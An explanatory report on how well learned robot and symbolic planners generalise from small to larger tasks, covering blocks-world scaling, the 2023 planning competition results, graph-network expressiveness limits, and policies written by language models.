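# Learned robot planners on larger and longer tasks: how reliably they generalise and how to measure it

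## What is a learned robot planner, and what changes when the task grows?

A robot planner is a system that chooses a robot's actions toward a goal, such as clearing a table or stacking boxes in a given order. In a learned planner, the choices depend at least partly on a model fitted to data: plans that an expert program found, recordings of a person steering the robot, or the outcomes of the robot's own attempts. Engineers usually fit the model on small tasks, with few objects and short plans, and then want it to handle larger ones. This aim is decades old; *Learning Generalized Reactive Policies using Deep Neural Networks* (Groshev, Goldstein and colleagues, 2017) cites work from 1972 on transferring knowledge from one planning problem to another.

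### A robot arm and some blocks

The standard example is the blocks world, in which a robot arm must rearrange n labelled blocks on a table into given towers, moving one block at a time. Planning researchers have used it more than any other example since the 1960s. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, admit that it has little direct practical significance, but defend it as a source of clear problems that allow both theorems and systematic experiments.

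A domain defines the kinds of facts that can hold and the kinds of actions that exist. In the version of the blocks world that Kvarnström teaches at Linköping University (*The State Space and Forward-Chaining State Space Search*, 2018), a block can stand on the table or on another block, its top can be clear, and the arm can hold a block or be empty. The four actions are taking a block from the table, putting one on the table, taking one off another block, and putting one on another block. Each action has preconditions (the arm must be empty before it can take anything) and effects.

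An instance adds the specific blocks, a starting state and a goal. A state is the full set of facts true at one moment. A goal is a smaller set of facts that must hold at the end, and it usually leaves many others unspecified. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. For example, if A sits on C, C sits on B, and the goal is only that A sits on B, one plan is to take A off C, put A on the table, take C off B, put C on the table, pick up A, and put A on B.

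Each of those six actions is a skill, a complete short behaviour that a real arm carries out with hundreds of small motor commands. An episode is one attempt at an instance, from the starting state until the robot reaches the goal, gives up or runs out of time.

A model can learn a policy, which is a rule that maps the current state and goal directly to the next action. It can also learn a heuristic, which is an estimate of the distance to the goal that a search program uses to decide which states to explore first.

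### Kinds of planner

A planner that searches keeps a list of states that it has worked out how to reach but not yet explored. It takes one off the list, works out every state one action away, adds those, and repeats. Without guidance, this takes far too long on large instances. For a task with 400 blocks, Kvarnström estimates about 10^1715 seconds for a computer that checks 10^20 states a second. A heuristic guides the search by picking the state to explore next. It might be a hand-written rule, such as counting the blocks not yet in their final place, or a learned model fitted to solved instances. If the heuristic is wrong, the planner mostly loses time. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Graph Learning for Planning* that such a search still finds a plan eventually if one exists, though it can take far longer than any time limit allows.

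A policy takes in the state and the goal and outputs an action without searching. The robot carries out the action, and the process repeats. If the policy chooses correctly, computation grows only in proportion to the length of the plan. But without a search to check its actions, a mistake may mean the robot never reaches a goal that was within reach. The two designs can share a model. Groshev and colleagues trained one network to output both the next action and the remaining plan length, and used the predicted length as a search heuristic.

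Blocks world leaves out geometry. A planner for a real arm must also choose how to grasp the block, where to put it down and how to move without hitting anything. Task and motion planning makes these geometric choices together with the choice of actions, because the two constrain each other. Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to put a pot on a burner. The obvious plan is to pick up the pot, carry it over and set it down. If a kettle is already on the burner, no grasp or path makes that plan work, so the planner has to find a sequence that moves the kettle first.

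A two-level ("bilevel") planner uses a symbolic description to choose skills and leaves the motion to a lower-level controller. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (Li, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes its usual parts. Predicates turn raw positions into facts such as "the hand is empty". Operators list what each skill requires and changes. Samplers propose the numbers a skill needs, such as the exact pose for a grasp. The planner uses the facts to find a sequence of skills, tries to fill in the numbers, and looks for alternatives if that fails. People used to write all these parts by hand, but *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) lists earlier work that learned each one from data.

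Vision-language-action models do not use the symbols. *MANGO* (2026), a paper on testing such models, formally describes a model that receives camera images, a written instruction and readings of the robot's own position at each control step, and returns a chunk, which is a short run of consecutive low-level actions. According to *VISOR* (2026), developers build these models by taking a network pre-trained on images and text and adding a component that outputs robot commands. Such a model needs no explicit list of blocks, because the number of objects is just a property of the image.

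A language model can also plan at the level of skills. Given a description of the scene and the goal, it writes a sequence of skills or a short program that calls them. Alternatively, it can write the domain and leave the search to a conventional planner. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) cites systems in which a language model drafted the predicates or the entire domain, and in one case people refined the draft.

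### What grows

Three labelled blocks can stand in 13 arrangements: six single towers, six ways to stack two blocks and leave the third alone, and one with everything on the table. Helmert (2026), in *State-Space Search*, lecture notes from the University of Basel, gives 58,941,091 arrangements for ten blocks and about 589 quadrillion for eighteen. These figures assume that no block is in the gripper. Kvarnström also counts the states in which the gripper holds a block and gets 22 for three blocks, which is the original 13 plus three choices of held block times three arrangements of the other two.

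| Blocks (n) | Arrangements | States, including a held block | Distinct one-block moves | Skills to rebuild everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 22 | 9 | 6 to 8 |
| 5 | 501 | 866 | 25 | 10 to 16 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 104,906,621 | 100 | 20 to 36 |

The columns grow at very different rates. Between three blocks and ten, the number of arrangements rises about 4.5 million times, while the plan grows from at most 8 skills to at most 36. A large number of arrangements doesn't in itself make an instance hard. Helmert notes that simple algorithms solve any blocks-world instance in time proportional to the number of blocks, and taking every tower apart and rebuilding from the bottom always works. But Gupta and Nau (1992) proved in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which puts it in a large family of problems with no known efficient general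 method.

Their analysis also supplies a formula for the horizon, the length of a task. Let q be the number of blocks already in their final place. Each of the other n − q blocks must move at least once. Sometimes blocks obstruct each other so that one has to wait on the table before it can go where it belongs; let r be the smallest number of such waiting moves. The shortest plan then has n − q + r moves. In the instance above, B is already in place and A has to wait once, so the answer is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. If every move takes one skill to pick up and one to put down, the horizon in skills is

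H = 2(n − q + r).

So object count and horizon can change independently. Adding a block that already stands where it may stay raises both n and q by one, so H stays the same while the number of possible states jumps. With the count fixed at ten blocks, the task takes two skills if one block is out of place and can go straight to its spot, but at least twenty if all ten are out of place. The object count therefore needs to be split into relevant and irrelevant objects. The goal alone does not determine which objects are relevant, since C has to move even though it does not appear in the goal "A on B".

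A task's horizon also depends on whether it is counted in skills or in control steps (individual commands to the robot), so "long-horizon" is ambiguous without a unit. In *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning*, Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) tested a system called BISON on a simulated arm that moves n blocks to locations of matching colour. Each block needs one pick and one place, so the task takes 2n skills, and they allowed up to 2,048n control steps per episode. For ten blocks, that is 20 skills and up to 20,480 control steps. Spreading the blocks farther apart, or using a controller that issues commands twice as often, would increase the number of control steps the task takes but leave the number of skills at 20.

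### Why a larger task is a different kind of change

Distribution shift is any mismatch between the distribution of the training data and that of the tasks a system later meets. Robot researchers worry about many kinds, including new lighting, a bumped camera and a mug of another colour. A robot trained in daylight and used under a lamp gets different images of the same 13 arrangements, but the possible states, the available actions and the correct plan don't change. If the vision system still recovers the right facts, the rest of the planner works on the same problems as in training.

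A size shift is a difference between training and test tasks in object count, horizon or both. Adding a fourth block raises the number of possible arrangements from 13 to 73, and every four-block state is new to a planner trained on three blocks. The added block can also change what the robot should do in an otherwise familiar situation. With A and B on the table and the goal "A on B", the right first step is to pick up A, but the robot can't do that if C is on top of A.

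The order of the whole plan can also change. In a task that Li and colleagues use, the training instances have one platform, which the robot climbs to reach an object or a container, and the test instances have two. The robot cannot move a platform with its hand full, so it has to arrange both before it grasps anything. If it grasped the object as soon as it could, it would be stuck with a full hand and a platform in the wrong place.

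Chen and colleagues, in *Graph Learning for Planning*, call this sort of learning inherently out-of-distribution, because training instances have bounded size and test instances do not. The usual tools for bounding a model's error therefore do not apply straightforwardly, since they assume that training and test data follow similar distributions.

In practice, the two kinds of shift often occur together. When a model works from camera images, adding blocks also hides more of them behind others and produces images unlike any in training. A failure on a crowded table may therefore be a failure of vision, and a test that changes only the number of blocks cannot show whether it is.

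### Running, solving and solving reliably

The claim that a planner generalises to larger tasks can mean several things. The weakest meaning is that the planner can run on them at all. Li and colleagues represent a state as a table with one row per object. An ordinary network built for three rows cannot take a fourth. A graph neural network applies the same learned weights to every object, so it accepts any number of rows, but its output on larger tasks may still be useless.

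A stronger claim is that the planner solves some larger instances. The usual measure is coverage, the fraction of test instances solved within stated limits on time or plan length. Coverage pooled over sizes can hide how performance changes with size. Suppose two planners each solve half of a test set spread evenly from one block to ten. One might solve every instance up to five blocks and none beyond, while the other solves half the instances at every size. Their pooled coverage is the same, but only the second solves any eight-block instances.

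Reliability is stronger still. It is the probability that the planner succeeds on a new task of a given size, and how much success varies across trials and training runs. Estimating it requires running repeated episodes at each size and training the model more than once.

The BISON paper reports policies that solve problems with 10,000 relevant objects in under a minute, but it states that this ignores low-level execution, so the result applies only to the symbolic half of the system. With the simulated arm included, Chen and colleagues tested one to ten objects, running ten episodes at each count for each of three trained models per environment. Nobody has tested whether the 10,000-object result holds with the arm included.

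### Why training sets are small

One difficulty with the obvious remedy, training on large tasks from the start, is producing the expert plans. Researchers often fit a heuristic to the shortest distance to the goal because an optimal planner can compute it without human help, but shortest plans become hard to find as tasks grow. Even in the blocks world, which specialists have studied for decades, Slaney and Thiébaux say their optimal planner can handle only up to about 150 blocks. The title of one of their reports, on methods that don't require the shortest plan, includes the phrase "ten thousand blocks in under a second". Most domains have no such specialised program.

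Training a policy can require even more than an optimal plan, because several actions may be equally good in a state and, as Chen and colleagues observe in *Graph Learning for Planning*, a single optimal plan does not show the others. In the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, entrants had one fixed time budget for producing training labels and fitting their models, so time spent solving large instances left less time to fit the models.

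Longer tasks also make demonstrations longer and harder to collect. Vision-language-action models typically learn from large sets of robot demonstrations, each with images, actions and an instruction (*LA4VLA*, 2026). BISON was trained on 200 successful three-object demonstrations per environment, which comes to 600 placements in the plain block task. With ten objects, 200 demonstrations would take 2,000 placements, and when a person is steering the arm, a slip on the ninth block can spoil the recording.

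Two hundred random starting states would include each of the 13 three-block arrangements about 15 times on average, but at most one in 295,000 of the ten-block arrangements.

Groshev and colleagues propose one way to reach larger instances, which they call leapfrogging. They use the heuristic learned on small instances to guide a search on somewhat larger ones, train on the plans the search finds, and repeat. Each round only reaches sizes at which the current heuristic still finds plans in reasonable time, and the instance someone needs solved may be larger than any in the last round.

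## How far do planners over symbolic descriptions carry from small problems to large ones?

A robot with a learned planner can fail on a larger task because it misread the scene, its arm slipped, or the planner chose the wrong actions. Most of the evidence on how planners handle larger problems comes from tests where only the planner's choices can cause failure. In these tests, the planner receives a correct list of facts, every action has exactly the effect that the domain defines, and a program checks the finished plan.

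Toyer and colleagues introduced Action Schema Networks, an early neural design for this setting, in 2018. An action schema is a template such as "put block x on block y", and each possible action is a copy with particular blocks filled in. The network has one unit for each action and each fact, and all copies of a template share their weights, so weights fitted on five blocks also define a network for fifty. In 2020, Rivlin, Hazan and Karpas trained a graph neural network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. Their policies for the blocks world worked on instances orders of magnitude larger than those in training, as Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026) recount in *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*. Other domains are harder, because in the blocks world a policy only has to find the simple rule of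 taking towers apart and rebuilding them.

### The 2023 competition

The learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition tested learned planners on the same ten domains. The rules required entrants to submit a learning program and a planning program, and the organisers ran both on domains the entrants had not seen, so nobody could tune a system to the test.

For each domain, the learning program received about 99 easy tasks and had 24 hours on one processor core (Seipp and Segovia-Aguas, 2023, *IPC 2023*). The planner then faced 30 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each. In the competition's Blocksworld domain, easy tasks had 5 to 30 blocks, medium tasks 35 to 150 and hard tasks 160 to 500. In Ferry, where a boat carries one car at a time, the number of cars ranged from one to a thousand.

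Each solved task earned C*/C points, where C is the length of the plan and C* is the length of the best plan known, so a plan twice as long as the best known earned half a point. The maximum total was 900.

The winner, GOFAI, scored 508.5. It learned which actions were worth generating and left the planning to a conventional search. Two conventional baselines scored higher. LAMA, a search planner with hand-designed heuristics and no learning, scored 517.6, and Fast Downward Stone Soup scored 574.1. Muninn, which used a graph network, scored 226.3, and a new version of Action Schema Networks scored 29.1.

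Engineering problems explain part of that gap. Muninn's developers had built it for graphics processors, but the organisers ran it without any, and all the other entrants crashed immediately in the first tests. Even so, no learned entrant beat LAMA overall. Later researchers have used the same tasks, but the domains are no longer secret while they design their planners, and they usually report coverage instead of plan quality.

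### From 29 blocks to 488

In this later work, the strongest Blocksworld result for a neural policy comes from *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026). Its system, GSP, needs no expert plans. It runs a search on a training task, fits a graph network to what the search found, and uses the improved network to guide the next search. This resembles the leapfrogging of Groshev and colleagues, but takes place within a single training run.

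The network takes a state s and an action a and outputs Q(s, a), an estimate of minus the number of steps left to the goal if the robot takes that action. The search always expands the pair with the highest value of

f(s, a) = g(s) + w·Q(s, a),

where g(s) is minus the number of steps taken so far and w is 2. When the search reaches a goal, the path proves that the goal is at most so many steps from each state along it, and training never lets the target for those pairs fall below what the search has already achieved. A move into a state with no further actions gets a fixed penalty. The loop does need a first success to start from. On a sliding puzzle with 24 tiles it never found one in training, and it solved none of the 1,000 test puzzles.

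The trained network can act as a policy, by taking the highest-scoring action at each step, or it can guide a search. The policy trained on Blocksworld tasks with at most 29 blocks and solved all 90 test tasks, including one with 488 blocks. The competition's example plans are up to 102 steps long in the training set and up to 1,786 in the test set. The policy also solved every task in Miconic, where a lift carries passengers, and in Spanner, where an agent walks down a one-way corridor collecting spanners that can each tighten one nut.

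Aichmüller and colleagues trained five times per domain and reported the run that did best on separate validation tasks. This is a common way to choose a model, but it means the 100% is the success rate of the best run of five, not the rate to expect from another run.

### What search buys and what it costs

Using the same network to guide a search lowered coverage in several domains, even though search can recover from a bad move. Coverage fell from 100% to 79% in Blocksworld, from 100% to 27% in Spanner, and from 73% to 57% in Transport, where vehicles deliver packages. It rose only in Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, from 14% to 32%, and in Floortile, where robots paint a grid, from 20% to 28%.

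One reason is the number of possible actions. The search was limited to 10,000 expanded states or one hour per task, and the hardest task in Childsnack, a domain about serving sandwiches, has 46.7 million possible actions at the first step.

The network's scores were also better at ranking actions within a state than at comparing states. Suppose its estimates for a large state are off by 50 steps. If the error is the same for every action available there, the policy still picks the right one. But a search has to compare that state with others it reached earlier, where the error may be 10 steps or 200, and it can use its whole budget on the wrong ones. Aichmüller and colleagues found that on training tasks the search eventually expanded hardly more states than the plan had steps. On larger tasks, the scores' accuracy in comparing states fell faster than their accuracy in ranking actions.

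When puzzles are the same size as those in training, search solves more of them than the policy does. On 1,000 Sokoban puzzles of that size, ten squares by ten with four boxes, the policy solved 681 and the search solved all 1,000. The search expanded 207 states on average for plans of 36 steps, and took about 22 seconds per puzzle, compared with about 4 for the policy.

A learned heuristic can also do worse than an older one. Aichmüller and colleagues ran the same search under the same budget with FF, a classic hand-designed heuristic. In Blocksworld, FF solved 12% of the tasks and the network solved 79%. In Rovers, where vehicles sample soil and take photographs, FF solved 31% and the network solved 11%.

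A design between the two uses search only to look a short way ahead. The planner in *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) runs a small breadth-first search from the current state and discards any state that contains no fact new to that search. The network scores the remaining states, and the planner jumps to the best one and never backtracks.

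Even this limited search takes a lot of computation as blocks are added, because the number of possible facts of the form "x on y" grows with the square of the number of blocks. The abstracted version counts "A on B" as new only if A has not yet sat on any block, or nothing has yet sat on B. This rule does not apply to facts that appear in the goal. The number of states the search keeps then grows only in proportion to the number of objects.

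On the 30 hard Blocksworld tasks, a policy with no lookahead solved 16, one with full lookahead solved 5, and one with abstracted lookahead solved all 30. Across the ten domains, the policy with abstracted lookahead solved 668 of 900 tasks, while LAMA solved 586 with an hour and 90 GB of memory per task.

These scores are inflated because each is the best result from five checkpoints run on the test tasks. They are also held down because every policy was stopped after 1,000 choices. In Ferry, a policy without lookahead uses at least two choices on each car it has to move, so it can't deliver more than 500 cars, and some tasks have up to 1,000. Six versions of the lookahead policy, differing in their search or their encoding, each solved exactly 20 of the 30 hard Ferry tasks, which suggests that the test limited their scores more than the networks did.

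### Planners that write the plan as text

PlanGPT, which Rossetti and colleagues published in 2024, treats planning as a language task. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, trained from scratch to read the starting state and goal as a string of tokens and write the plan one token at a time. On tasks of familiar size it works to some extent. On larger ones it fails almost completely, and Fritzsche, Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning*, trace this to four properties of its input:

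- Names of objects are arbitrary. With eight objects and eight available names, the same task has 40,320 different spellings, and the network has to learn that they are equivalent.
- Some names carry information. In VisitAll, where a robot must visit every cell of a grid, PlanGPT keeps names that contain the coordinates, so the network can memorise particular cells.
- Facts have no natural order, but the network reads them in one.
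- The network learns a separate marker for each position in the text. A larger task is longer and reaches positions whose markers training never touched.

Their own transformer takes the facts as an unordered set, without position markers. Training presents each task twice, with different object names, and penalises differences in the model's internal activity between the two versions. The model still has a fixed number of names, so it cannot handle a task with more objects than names.

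Gupta and colleagues' model predicts the next state instead of the next action. It describes a state by counting local patterns, such as how many blocks have an unsatisfied goal and a clear top, which gives a list of the same length for any number of blocks. The model predicts how those counts should change. A program then uses the domain's rules to work out every state one legal action away and picks the one closest to the prediction, so every action in the plan is legal.

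The two papers use the same training and test tasks. The table shows each system's best configuration on tasks larger than any in training.

| Domain | Training size | Larger test size | PlanGPT | Symmetry-aware transformer | Next-state model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 4 to 7 blocks | 9 to 17 blocks | 0% | 13% | 50% |
| Gripper | 2 to 8 balls | 12 to 42 balls | 0% | 79% | 42% |
| VisitAll | 1 to 16 cells | 24 to 121 cells | 2% | 64% | 100% |
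| Logistics | 1 to 5 goals | 7 to 15 goals | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The next-state model learned Blocksworld from only nine training tasks. The test set is also small, so 50% means 10 tasks out of 20. For Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, Gupta and colleagues report both 42% and 25% for what appears to be the same model.

The table also reports the best configuration for each domain, so someone who had to pick one in advance for all four domains would get worse results than it suggests. The decision-tree version of the next-state model did best in Blocksworld and VisitAll but solved none of the larger Gripper tasks, where a recurrent network did better. The symmetry-aware transformer reached 79% in Gripper by re-reading the state after each action, but the same procedure scored 0% on larger Blocksworld tasks.

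"Larger" also means something different here, since seventeen blocks is within the competition's easy band. Fritzsche and colleagues built new tasks partly because PlanGPT's original benchmarks had no dedicated set of larger tasks, and their training and test sets overlapped heavily.

### Planners that a language model writes

A language model can also write one program per domain, which is then used for every task in that domain. Corrêa and colleagues asked models to write a heuristic in Python. They took 25 candidates from each model, kept the one that did best on the training tasks, and used it in a simple search. Their leaderboard covers 720 tasks from eight of the competition's domains. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model on it, leads with 450 solved tasks, ahead of Stone Soup with 448 and LAMA with 396.

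GPT-5's heuristics and Stone Soup solved nearly the same number of tasks overall, but their results differed by domain. In Floortile, Rovers and Sokoban together, GPT-5's heuristics solved 82 tasks and Stone Soup solved 127. In the other five domains, GPT-5's heuristics solved 368 and Stone Soup solved 321. The ranking of models also varies by domain. In Blocksworld, the heuristic from DeepSeek R1 solved 66 tasks and the one from o1 solved 29, though each model's heuristics solved 373 overall.

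A newer model than GPT-5 (2025) has since gone much further with a different kind of program. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra write a policy as a short list of rules that can store an object in a named slot and move between phases. In Ferry, for example, a slot holds the next car, and the phases are selecting it, boarding, crossing and unloading.

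A second copy of the model proposes tasks on which the rules might fail, and the first revises the rules. A separate program checks that the rules can never run forever, and this proof holds for any number of objects. The program uses only the training tasks to verify that the rules reach the goal.

In nine of the ten competition domains, the resulting rules solved all 90 test tasks without search. Each of these nine policies cost about $1 to $2.50 in model usage. Across the competition and a second benchmark, almost no training task had more than 65 objects, while the largest test task had 19,615.

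Drexler and colleagues add a "choose" rule for domains where a single wrong move can make the goal unreachable. The rule marks a decision at which the program can try one object and, if that fails, go back and try another. They prove that such a program needs little memory however large the task is, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of real choices.

In the second benchmark, the rules solved 676 of 690 tasks in the 23 domains where they contained no choices. In the ten domains where they did contain choices, the rules solved 183 of 300 tasks and LAMA solved 193. In that benchmark's version of Sokoban, the rules solved 3 of 30 tasks and LAMA solved 22. A conventional planner such as LAMA therefore still does better where search is unavoidable.

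The nine perfect scores call for some caution. The model saw the task generator's source code, so it could rely on regularities that the domain's rules don't guarantee. The domains are also public. In 2023, Seipp and Segovia-Aguas published a strategy that works at any size for each of the nine domains that the rules solve completely, and said that Sokoban has none. The model may have recalled such strategies from its training text, or it may have found them because they exist and are short. A test on unseen domains, as in the original competition, would help distinguish between these explanations.

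### One benchmark, ten answers

The next table compares the main systems by the percentage of the 90 test tasks they solved in each domain. The LAMA figures are from Drexler and colleagues, who ran it for 30 minutes per task with about 8 GB of memory. "Lookahead policy" refers to the abstracted version, and "written rules" refers to those of GPT-6 Astra.

| Domain | LAMA | GSP policy | GSP search | Lookahead policy | GPT-5 heuristic | Written rules |
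|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 68 | 100 | 79 | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| Miconic | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spanner | 33 | 100 | 27 | 100 | 76 | 100 |
| Ferry | 77 | 87 | 77 | 89 | – | 100 |
| Transport | 73 | 73 | 57 | 96 | 78 | 100 |
| Satellite | 99 | 61 | 33 | 98 | – | 100 |
| Childsnack | 39 | 41 | 29 | 71 | 68 | 100 |
| Rovers | 78 | 24 | 11 | 74 | 44 | 100 |
| Sokoban | 46 | 14 | 32 | 14 | 33 | 44 |
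| Floortile | 12 | 20 | 28 | 0 | 13 | 100 |
| All ten | 62 | 62 | 47 | 74 | – | 94 |

LAMA and the GSP policy each solve 62% of the tasks, but their results differ widely by domain. The policy solves three times as many Spanner tasks as LAMA, while LAMA solves more than three times as many Rovers tasks. GSP generalises to larger problems in Blocksworld but not in Rovers, and an average over domains cannot show whether a new domain will resemble Blocksworld or Rovers.

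The comparison with LAMA also depends on LAMA's time and memory limits. It solves 68 of the 90 Rovers tasks in the runs of Corrêa and colleagues, which allowed 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory, and 78 with an hour and 90 GB.

Some low scores reflect a failure to learn small tasks rather than a breakdown as tasks grew. In Floortile, robots paint a grid in a checkerboard pattern and cannot cross a painted tile, so a robot that paints in the wrong order can trap itself. The written rules show that a policy for large grids exists, but the lookahead policy solved none of the 30 easy tasks, some of which are no larger than those in training, and GSP never solved all of its training tasks. Both systems learn mainly from their own successes, which are rare in Floortile.

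Sokoban's difficulty is more fundamental. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and deciding whether a puzzle has a solution is PSPACE-complete, so researchers believe it is harder than the NP problems. If a policy that picks each move by a quick calculation and never backtracks solved every puzzle, it would make that decision fast. The lookahead policy solved 13 of the 30 easy puzzles, which have up to four boxes, and none of the medium ones, which have at least five. LAMA solved all 30 easy puzzles and 14 medium ones, but no hard ones.

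On Rovers, the lookahead planner of Aichmüller and colleagues solved 30 of 30 easy tasks, 24 medium and 13 hard, the kind of decline people usually mean when they say a planner stops generalising. A policy with the same encoding but no lookahead solved 30, 13 and none. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute much of that difference to a limit of standard graph networks, which cannot represent some distinctions that matter in Rovers. With lookahead, the network does not have to make those distinctions. Results grouped into three difficulty bands can't show where within a band the decline begins. That requires results for each problem size, such as the curves reported by Gros and colleagues.

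## Why do more objects break a learned planner?

The limits of graph networks help explain the failures on large Rovers tasks, but other planners lose coverage for unrelated reasons. For example, the search may spend time on irrelevant objects, or the gripper may have no room to close. These problems need different fixes, and a drop in the coverage score is not enough to determine which one occurred.

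### Fixed sizes and names

The simplest cause is a network built for a fixed number of objects. In the blocks world with a gripper, n blocks give 2n² possible actions, so three blocks give 18 and ten give 200. A policy network with 18 outputs has no output for moving a fourth block. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023) avoid this problem by having the policy choose among next states instead of named actions. Their network compares the current state with each state one action away and turns the comparisons into probabilities, so the same weights handle any number of next states.

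Engineers can also pad the input, for example by giving the network ten slots and filling the seven that a three-block task doesn't need with zeros. The network can then run on ten blocks, but training never adjusted the weights for those seven slots because their inputs were always zero. Placing the three blocks in random slots trains all the weights, but training still never fills more than three slots at once.

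Object names cause a related problem, as PlanGPT's failures showed. If the program that generates the training tasks always gives the name b1 to the bottom block of the goal tower, a network can learn to place b1 first without learning how to tell which block goes at the bottom. Shuffling the names removes that shortcut.

### What a graph network computes

Graph networks avoid both problems because they apply the same weights to every object and ignore names. The design that Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, use works by message passing:

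1. Every object gets a vector, here a list of 64 numbers, which at first contains no information about that object.
2. For each true fact, such as "A on B", a small network takes in the vectors of A and B and outputs a message for each of them. All "on" facts share one small network, and each other kind of fact has its own. Goal facts count as further kinds.
3. Each object merges its incoming messages, number by number, with a smooth version of the maximum. Another network uses the result to update the object's vector.
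4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for L rounds. The network then adds up all the vectors and computes an estimate of the distance to the goal from the sum.

The robot takes the action that leads to the state with the lowest estimate.

Information moves one fact further in each round. After the first round, a block's vector depends only on blocks that share a fact with it. After L rounds, it depends only on objects at most L facts away.

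Suppose L is 30, as in most of these experiments, and the goal is to clear block X, which is at the bottom of a tower of 80 blocks next to a tower of 100. The robot should take the top block off X's tower. But that block is 79 facts away from X, so it has the same vector as the top block of the other tower. Removing either block leads to states with the same collection of vectors, so the sum and the estimate are also the same, and the network has no basis for choosing the right tower. If X's tower had only 50 blocks, the network could tell the two towers apart, because information from X and from the top block would meet in the middle.

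Ståhlberg and colleagues tested the limit on a version of Spanner in which the agent can also walk backwards, so a wrong step never makes the task unsolvable. With ten rounds, the policy solved 12 of 36 test tasks, whose corridors have up to 50 locations. They then added a fact for every pair of locations in which one lies beyond the other. This lets the network compute the distance to the exit in a single round by counting the locations beyond the current one. With these facts, the policy solved 31 tasks using five rounds and all 36 using two.

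The extra facts take a lot of time and memory to process, since a corridor of 100 locations can need up to 10,000 of them. Adding rounds also takes more time and memory, and it raises the limit without removing it.

### Distinctions that more rounds cannot recover

Some pairs of states get the same estimate however many rounds the network runs, even though they need different plans. In Logistics, for example, trucks carry packages within a city and planes carry them between cities. Two states might each have two cities that are alike, with each city containing one truck with a package on board and one package's destination. In the first state, each package is already in its destination's city. In the second, the destinations are swapped, so both packages have to fly.

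Every object has the same surroundings in both states. Each package is in a truck, each truck is in a city, and each city contains one truck and one destination. Message passing collects only descriptions of these surroundings, so it produces identical vectors for the two states, even though the robot should act differently in each.

In logic, this limit corresponds to the number of variables a formula can use. A standard graph network can make only distinctions that can be expressed in C2, first-order logic with two variables and counting. Counting allows statements such as "at least three blocks are clear". With two variables, a formula can refer to only two objects at a time, though it can reuse a variable once it no longer needs the earlier object. To state that a truck and a destination are in the same city, a formula has to refer to the truck's location, the destination and the city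 together, which takes three variables. In 2024 work cited by Chen and colleagues, Horčík and Šír tested which planning states graph networks can distinguish.

In policy-gradient experiments on Logistics by Ståhlberg and colleagues, one policy solved 8 of 22 test tasks. It took 7,981 steps on those 8, while the shortest plans total 125. A rule against revisiting states kept it moving until it happened to reach the goal. Such wandering can succeed on small tasks, but as tasks grow, the number of states grows much faster than any practical step limit. When the researchers added facts recording whether each package was in the same city as its destination, the share of tasks solved rose from 36% to 91%. It reached 100% when they also changed the training objective from short plans to a high chance of reaching the goal without going in circles.

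Whether a domain exceeds C2 can depend on how a person writes it down. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2024) describes a robot that crosses a grid with blocked cells. A standard graph network can find the way if each cell is an object, but not if the objects are the column and row numbers, with facts such as "the robot is at column 3, row 2", because a step between neighbouring cells then involves three numbers. In that form, the standard network solved 60% of test grids that were at most slightly larger than those in training, so size explains little of the failure.

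### Remedies for the logical limit

Extra facts work if a person knows which ones the domain needs. Ståhlberg and colleagues (2024) changed the network's input instead. Their network, R-GNN[1], has a vector for each pair of objects. If one fact links A and B and another links B and C, R-GNN adds a "triangle" fact that connects the pairs AB, BC and AC. This lets the network combine "the package is in the truck" with "the truck is at the depot". Using a vector for every triple would be more powerful, but 50 objects would then require 125,000 vectors instead of 2,500.

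The next table shows the percentage of larger test tasks solved in five domains. "All triangles" adds every possible triangle fact. "Attention" is an Edge Transformer, which also combines all triangles but weights them by attention.

| Domain | Standard | Selected triangles, R-GNN[1] | All triangles | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 50 | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| VisitAll, by coordinates | 25 | 100 | 95 | 15 |
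| Grid | 45 | 75 | 50 | 5 |
| Rovers | 45 | 70 | 55 | – |
| Gripper | 100 | 61 | 100 | 22 |

C2 is enough for Gripper, and there the selected triangles lowered coverage. Ståhlberg and colleagues attribute this to the large number of messages, which slows training. In the other four domains, the network with all triangles can represent more than R-GNN[1] in theory but solved fewer tasks. Evidently, training does not always find a rule that the network can represent. Each figure comes from only 18 to 20 tasks, and from whichever of three trained models did best on validation tasks.

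The 2026 lookahead planner of Aichmüller and colleagues reduces what the network has to represent. In Delivery, where an agent carries packages across a grid, the short search finds the way to the next package by itself. The network only has to rank the states at the end of such jumps, and n packages take exactly 2n jumps regardless of grid size. This helps with both long distances and the logical limit. To save memory, the network processes the whole lookahead tree at once, representing each future state by one added object and only the facts that differ from the present state.

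Symbolic learners often have the same limit, because the usual grammars for building features use at most two variables. Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, argue that richer grammars would remove the limit but generate far more candidate features. Their algorithm can handle hundreds of thousands of features, while earlier symbolic methods could handle a few hundred. One feature in their blocks-world example counts the blocks above a target however tall the tower is, which a graph network with 30 rounds of message passing can't do.

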